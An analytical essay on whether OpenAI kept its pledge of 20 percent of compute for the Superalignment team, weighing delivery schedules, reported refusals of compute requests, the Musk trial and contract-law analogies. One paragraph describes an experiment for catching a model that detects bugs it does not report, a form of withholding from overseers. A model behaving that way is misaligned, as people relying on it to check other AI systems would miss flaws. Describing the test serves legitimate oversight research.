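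The back-loaded schedule comes closest to the one to two percent that Farrow and Marantz's sources say the team received. That does not show that OpenAI was following the schedule. Kahn's source may have picked its numbers because they resembled what the team was getting.

With a total of 80 units, that schedule also depends on the company's compute growing. A company that still had 100 units in the fourth year could hardly give 77 of them to one kind of research while training new models and running ChatGPT.

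### The case for late delivery

Leike planned to use most of the compute late, which is the best reason to think OpenAI could deliver most of it late. He told Filan that the team planned to spend two years finding techniques it trusted and a third year mostly finishing the automated alignment researcher. He expected almost all the work after the first two years to be engineering.

Leike wanted the most compute for running the finished system. AI workers were easier to add than people, he said, because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". If the system could do 99 percent of the team's tasks, the people on it could focus on the remaining 1 percent, and the team might produce a hundred times as much research. If AI began improving very quickly, he hoped automated researchers could keep up by doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. That would take an enormous number of GPUs, but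 the work couldn't start until the system existed and the team trusted it.

Leike also said the team still had to learn how to use the compute wisely, so 20 units from the first day might have been too much.

AI progress since then has roughly matched Leike's timetable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a tenth of researchers were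 using more than $7,000 worth. The whole research organization was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human work. Heavy use of automated research therefore arrived around the start of the pledge's fourth year.

However, these figures cover all of OpenAI's research. Leike told Wiblin that his team's job was to make an automated machine learning researcher trustworthy enough to do alignment research. The team was not trying to make the system good at machine learning research, which he expected to happen anyway. OpenAI wrote in September that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but the same system can also be used to make models more powerful.

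OpenAI also does not expect to have a fully automated AI researcher until March 2028, eight months after the pledge ends. If it has been saving the compute for that system, it will miss the pledge's deadline. To meet it, OpenAI would have to use the compute on the less capable agents it has now, or on ordinary experiments.

### The case against leaving it to the end

Leike's timetable is also a good argument against providing almost nothing in the early years, because the team could not choose its techniques by mid-2025 without trying them first. He told Wiblin there were "so many interesting experiments we can run now", and he told Filan that the team wanted to test all the main proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI to find out which worked best.

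In one of the experiments he described, researchers check whether a model reports the problems it can detect. They plant bugs in some samples of computer code. They train one copy of the model, the detector, to tell the damaged samples from the good ones, and ask another copy, the critic, to describe any bugs it finds. If the detector recognizes 90 percent of the damaged samples but the critic points out the bug in only 60 percent, the model can detect many bugs that it does not report, and people who relied on it to check another AI system would miss them.

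A team comparing several methods of supervision would have to run tests like this for each one, and repeat them on larger models to see whether the results held. These tests take far less compute than running thousands of automated researchers. But if OpenAI did not provide enough for the early experiments, there might never be a trustworthy system to run with the rest of the compute.

Compute that arrives just before the deadline also can't do much to help meet it. OpenAI meant to solve the problem by July 2027, when the four years for the compute also end. Leike told Filan that large training runs usually take a few months. A team that received its GPUs in May 2027 might not finish even one in time. He also warned that superintelligence might arrive in less than four years, in which case the team would have to change its plan. If OpenAI had scheduled most of the compute for the fourth year,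 that compute would then come too late.

Delay also greatly reduces what OpenAI gives up to keep the promise. GPU time cannot be stored, so under a back-loaded schedule the company uses its chips for other work from 2023 to 2026 and gives researchers time on its chips later. By then it has far more computing power, and the same amount of compute is a much smaller share of the total.

If OpenAI has given superintelligence alignment one unit of compute ever since July 2023, it has provided 3.4 unit-years and has seven months left to provide the rest. That would take about 29 units throughout those seven months if the total is 20 unit-years, and about 132 if it is 80. If the original 100 units represent what OpenAI was running at the end of 2023, Epoch AI's estimates and forecast imply that it will have roughly 5,000 by the end of this year. It could therefore catch up by using about 0.6 percent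 of its compute for the smaller total or 2.6 percent for the larger one, whereas providing 20 units in 2023 would have taken 20 percent.

OpenAI's spending has grown just as much. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Farrow and Marantz say the pledged compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars. A billion dollars is less than a tenth of 1 percent of $1.4 trillion.

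How much researchers lose from a delay depends partly on whether OpenAI promised them particular chips or an amount of computing power. If it promised the chips it had in 2023, the researchers would be working on aging hardware by 2027. If it promised an amount of computing power, it can provide that with fewer, newer chips. Epoch AI's and Friar's figures imply that OpenAI got about 1.7 times as much computing power from each gigawatt at the end of 2025 as two years earlier.

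Even then, researchers may be able to do less with the same compute, because the models they need to study have grown. Leike wanted to run automated interpretability on the whole of OpenAI's biggest model. If that takes ten times as much compute in 2027 as it would have in 2023, the promised compute will cover only a tenth as much of the model.

Providing the compute later does not make up for experiments that people needed to run in 2024 to decide how far to trust AI agents. A defender of OpenAI can fairly reply that, for some work, compute is more useful to alignment researchers now because agents can write code and run experiments for them.

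Finally, if nothing is due until July 2027, nobody can check the promise before then. With yearly targets, managers who fell short in the first year would have had to explain why while the people they had promised the compute to were still there to complain. Sutskever and Leike, who signed the announcement, both left before the first year ended.

### What an honest plan for late delivery would have looked like

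Leike's statements in 2023 best fit a rising schedule, with enough compute for experiments at first and much more once the automated researcher was ready. OpenAI could have put such a plan on a single page. The plan would have stated the total and a minimum for each year, based on the experiments the team wanted to run. It would also have listed the tests the automated researcher had to pass before the large increase, and allowed that increase to come early if AI progressed faster than expected. Since OpenAI has to arrange its compute years ahead, the plan would have reserved capacity for the fourth year. It would also have named someone to take over the compute if the team closed.

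The yearly amounts might have been 4, 8, 20 and 48 unit-years, for a total of 80. The team would then have received about 3.5 unit-years by the time OpenAI dissolved it. That is less than the 4.3 it would have received at 5 percent each year, although the four-year total is four times as large. A small allocation in the first year therefore does not prove bad faith. But under such a plan, the researchers would have known what to expect in the second year and could have objected if they did not get it.

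Nobody has reported that OpenAI had such a plan. Kahn's source said the team never learned which schedule applied. OpenAI reassessed research budgets every quarter, so its ordinary budgeting could not guarantee the team any compute in 2027.

In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, senators asked OpenAI what steps it would take to meet the pledge. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would provide the compute over multiple years.

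OpenAI may have had a private schedule. It had good reason to hide one from competitors, who could have learned from it how much compute the company expected to have. It is much harder to think of a reason to hide it from Leike's team, which needed to know when the compute would arrive to plan its research.

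## Whether refusing the team's requests broke the pledge

If OpenAI could choose when to deliver the compute, it could turn down some requests without breaking its promise. Whether the refusals broke the pledge depends on how much compute the team already had, how much OpenAI owed it by then, and why the managers refused. Anonymous sources have given rough estimates of what the team had, but little is known about the managers' reasons.

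### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

OpenAI gives each research team a compute budget and reassesses it every quarter. A team that starts a new project between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, meaning GPUs beyond its budget. About six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team's regular budgets were far below 20 percent and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and Murati and others took part in the decisions.

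The low budgets are stronger evidence of a breach than the refused requests. If OpenAI had promised the team 20 units of compute and budgeted 20, it could have refused a request for one more without breaking the pledge. If it had budgeted only 2, the team would have been 18 units short even if it had never asked for more. OpenAI had time to review the team's budget about three times before it closed the team, and by these accounts it never brought the budget close to the promised share.

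The flex requests make the low budgets harder to excuse. They suggest that the researchers had projects ready and could have used more GPUs. They also mean that senior managers knew the team wanted more, so the shortage was not a scheduling oversight.

Kahn does not report how many requests the team made, how many GPUs it asked for, or how often OpenAI refused other teams. If OpenAI also refused most other teams, the refusals suggest a general shortage of GPUs. That would make the managers' decisions easier to understand, although researchers need a guaranteed share most when GPUs are scarce.

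Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Those who feared for their jobs presumably still worked at OpenAI, so the complaints probably did not come only from people who had quit. The risk they took by talking is some reason to believe them. However, people familiar with a team's work may not have seen its budget, and Kahn does not say which of his sources had. Quartz repeated the account the same week but relied on his reporting, so its article is not additional evidence.

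### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute problems got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. One disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts imply that the team had compute problems before the crisis. Leike's resignation posts, in which he wrote about "the past few months", fit the five sources' account better.

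If the five sources are right, the team may have suffered because Sutskever had lost his influence. That would be a poor excuse, since a public promise should not depend on one executive's standing. If the sixth source is right, OpenAI may never have seriously tried to deliver the compute, which would fit Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic.

An early shortage could also be innocent, since a new team needs time to plan large experiments and OpenAI may have needed time to free up GPUs in use for other work. These reasons explain a slow first quarter better than a slow third quarter. None of the sources described an earlier period in which OpenAI had delivered the full share.

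### The estimate of one to two percent

Kahn did not give a figure for the team's share. The estimate of 1 to 2 percent comes from Farrow and Marantz's anonymous sources, and Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, repeated it the same day in a summary of their article. The summary gives no total or date for the percentage, which could be a share of the compute OpenAI was running at the time or of what it had secured by July 2023. If the estimate counts chips rather than computing power, the team's real share was even smaller, because it reportedly had the oldest hardware.

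The estimate is consistent with what Kahn's sources said two years earlier and adds a number, but it may not be independent confirmation. The team had only about 25 members when it closed, and few others would have known its budget, so some of the same people may have talked to both publications.

### The Musk trial

A trial in the spring of 2026 might have produced better evidence, because lawyers could question former OpenAI staff under oath. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Press coverage of the trial does not appear to include a figure for the Superalignment team's compute.

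Sutskever, who should have known the figure for at least the first few months, testified on 11 May. He mentioned the team he had helped lead, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026), a news report on his testimony that focuses on his relationship with Altman and his part in the firing.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another safety team, AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that when OpenAI closed her team, its members could look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, and left. This is weak evidence about the Superalignment team, but it shows that reassigning researchers does not guarantee their research will continue.

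The site also reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would close, although OpenAI had already closed it in May of that year. Either she or the reporter probably confused the two closures.

On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She was talking about OpenAI as a whole. Her answer does not support the argument that OpenAI held back safety research by denying it GPUs. Leike's plan for the Superalignment team had depended on a great many GPUs.

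The advisory jury sided with Altman. Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether it kept the compute pledge.

### Converting the estimate to 2023 compute

The estimate of 1 to 2 percent is comparable with the promised 20 percent only if both are shares of the same total. Suppose the estimate is a share of the capacity OpenAI was running at the time, and that this capacity grew at a steady rate of threefold a year, from about 0.12 gigawatts when OpenAI announced the pledge to 0.3 gigawatts when it closed the team 317 days later. The average over that period is just under 0.2 gigawatts, almost the same as the capacity at the end of 2023.

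Under this assumption, converting to a share of end-of-2023 capacity barely changes the result. A team that always had 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's total capacity at the time would also have averaged 1 to 2 percent of the end-of-2023 capacity. The next table compares what the team received over its existence with what OpenAI would have owed it by the day the team closed.

| Base | Team's average share of the base | Received, if 20 percent was due each year | Received, if 5 percent was due each year |
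|---|---|---|---|
| Running in July 2023 | 1.7–3.3% | 8–17% of the amount due | 33–67% of the amount due |
| Running at the end of 2023 | 1–2% | 5–10% | 20–40% |
| Running in July 2023, plus orders through 2024 | 1–2% of the chips that had arrived | 5–10% | 20–40% |
| All compute, whenever acquired | 1–2% | 5–10% | 20–40% |

The last two rows match because both bases would have included every chip OpenAI was running before May 2024. With either base, OpenAI would have owed the team 20 percent of everything it was running, so the estimate needs no conversion.

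The first row is the most favorable to OpenAI. By the time OpenAI closed the team, 2 percent of its compute would have equaled 5 percent of what it was running in July 2023. Assuming the smallest base, the higher estimate and the smaller total, the team would therefore have reached the promised rate just as OpenAI disbanded it, but would still have fallen short over the whole period.

### Judging the refusals under each reading

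OpenAI was behind on all four bases under either yearly schedule, though by different amounts. The verdicts below therefore apply whichever base is used, provided the anonymous estimates are roughly right.

In the table, "clear breach" means OpenAI failed to provide compute it owed and can no longer make it up. "Shortfall" means it was behind in May 2024 but can still catch up by July 2027. "No breach yet" means the refusals do not show that it had failed to provide any compute it owed.

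| Who could use the compute | 20 percent due each year | 5 percent due each year | Most due in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Superalignment team | Clear breach | Clear breach | No breach yet from the refusals, but a clear breach when OpenAI closed the team |
| Any team working on superintelligence alignment | Shortfall, unless other teams used the rest | Shortfall, unless other teams used the rest | No breach yet |
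| Everyone working on safety | No breach yet | No breach yet | No breach yet |

In the top row, the refusals alone would have caused only a shortfall. OpenAI could have made up for a shortfall in one quarter by giving the team more GPUs in the next, but not after it closed the team.

The bottom row makes OpenAI look better than it should. If the pledge covered all of OpenAI's safety work, one team's budget is almost no evidence of whether the company was keeping it, so OpenAI may still have fallen short.

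The middle row best fits what Leike and OpenAI said in 2023, and Leike's research plan suggests a schedule somewhere between the last two columns, with a modest amount at first and much more later. If the base is 100 units, the team received between 0.8 and 1.7 unit-years before it closed. The illustrative plan in which the yearly amounts rose from 4 to 48 would have given it 3.5 over the same period. By that measure, the team received a quarter to a half of its share, even though the plan saved most of the compute for later. But a plan that started with only 1 unit in the first year would have put OpenAI roughly on schedule, and the announcement did not rule out such a plan.

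### Breaking a promise before it is due

A person can break a promise before the deadline. In *Hochster v De la Tour*, an English case from 1853, De la Tour had hired Hochster as a courier for a European tour starting on 1 June, then wrote to him in May that he had changed his mind. Hochster sued before June. De la Tour argued that he could not have broken the contract before the work was due to start. The court sided with Hochster, reasoning that he would otherwise have had to keep himself free for a job he knew he would not get.

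A party can break a contract before performance is due, which lawyers call anticipatory repudiation. American courts generally recognize it when someone clearly says they will not do what they promised, or chooses to do something that makes keeping the promise impossible. Expressing doubts or performing badly at first is not enough. OpenAI's pledge was probably not a contract, but the reason for the rule still applies. If researchers learned in 2024 that the compute was not coming, it would be unreasonable to expect them to wait until July 2027 to complain.

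The refused requests do not meet this test, because a manager who turns down a project this quarter may still intend to provide the compute in 2026. Murati's reported answer to Leike comes closer. By calling the commitment unrealistic, she implied that OpenAI would not deliver the compute later either. If she spoke for the company, Leike had good reason to treat the promise as abandoned.

The law usually lets people take back a repudiation if the other side has not yet acted on it. Kwon's letter to the senators could count as taking it back, since he wrote that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment. But Leike had resigned more than two months earlier, so the letter came too late for him.

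Closing the team could count as making delivery impossible, depending on who was supposed to get the compute. If OpenAI owed it to the team, closing the team was like promising to sell someone a house and then selling it to somebody else. If OpenAI had instead promised the compute to the research problem, it could still keep the pledge after closing the team, but only if other researchers used the compute to work on that problem.

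American contract law also lets a party with good reason to worry demand assurance that the other side will perform, even if the other side has not clearly backed out. The party may treat a failure to give that assurance within a reasonable time as a repudiation. The senators' letter of July 2024 was a similar demand, although OpenAI had not made the promise to them.

How much assurance a company needs to give depends partly on its record. By July 2024 OpenAI had closed the team and had not answered Kahn's detailed report of refused requests, so a bare statement that it was keeping the pledge was weak assurance.

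### Good faith and the missing plan

American courts also read a duty of good faith into every contract, and it matters most when the contract leaves one side free to decide something. In a related case from 1917, *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, a fashion designer had given Otis Wood the exclusive right to market her endorsements in return for half the profits. When he sued her for making endorsements without him, she argued that he had never promised to do anything. The New York Court of Appeals held that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, because otherwise she might have received nothing in return for the exclusive rights.

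OpenAI similarly left itself free to decide when the compute would arrive, so by analogy it should have used that freedom for reasons connected with the research. A manager could in good faith have refused a request because the experiment was badly designed or because it made sense to wait for a better model, but not because the GPUs could make more money serving customers. OpenAI had promised the share to protect alignment research from that kind of competition.

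The available evidence about the managers' reasons does not settle which of these happened. Murati's reported remark suggests they did not take the commitment seriously. So does the team's belief that better chips went to work that made money, though OpenAI disputes that belief. But Kahn does not report the reasons managers gave for refusing particular requests.

The best evidence that OpenAI was only delaying the compute would be a plan to deliver it later. If OpenAI had reserved a large block of GPUs for 2026, for example, its managers could have pointed to that block when they refused requests in 2024. Nobody has reported such a plan. Not having one would not prove that OpenAI meant to break its promise, but managers cannot honestly call a refusal a postponement if nobody has decided when the compute will come.

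OpenAI needed a plan for the compute even more after it closed the team, because the researchers most likely to ask for it no longer had a shared budget. OpenAI said other groups would absorb their work, but it did not say who would take over their claim to the 20 percent. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to talk to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have recognized the term, since OpenAI's chief scientist has described alignment as a research priority. The reply is therefore weak evidence that the research had stopped, but it doesn't suggest that anyone had a well-known claim to the 20 percent.

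The duty of good faith supports only limited criticism of OpenAI. Courts use it to stop people from abusing a choice that a contract gives them, but generally not to add an obligation that conflicts with the contract's terms. OpenAI did not promise a yearly minimum, so the duty cannot turn the pledge into a promise of 20 percent every year. At most, it would require OpenAI to make a reasonable start and to have some intention of providing the rest.

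### The ordinary budgeting defense

A defender of OpenAI can say that refusing some requests for GPUs is a normal part of a manager's job. Managers have to compare projects from many teams, and they may know about a training run or product launch that the team asking for GPUs does not. Leike had expected to argue for extra compute, which implies that his requests could be refused. The pledge also covered four years, and the team existed for less than one.

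This defends any single refusal well, and it would defend all of them if the team had already been getting its share. But the pledge was supposed to set aside some of OpenAI's compute so that the team wouldn't have to compete for it every quarter. If alignment researchers had to compete for GPUs on the same terms as everyone else, they gained nothing from the pledge in those quarters.

OpenAI can also argue that other teams were using compute on superintelligence alignment, so the Superalignment team's budget was only part of the total. If the pledge meant 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI was running each year, those teams would have had to use 18 or 19 percent, which is 9 to 19 times as much as the Superalignment team. Leike expected other groups to use much of the compute eventually. But in December 2023 his team still described its techniques as proofs of concept, so other groups probably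 had few of its methods to scale up before May 2024.

The argument is more believable if only 5 percent was due each year, because other teams would have had to use just 3 or 4 percent. OpenAI was training new models and looking for better ways to supervise them, so they could plausibly have used that much, although Kwon did not tell the senators which teams had done so.
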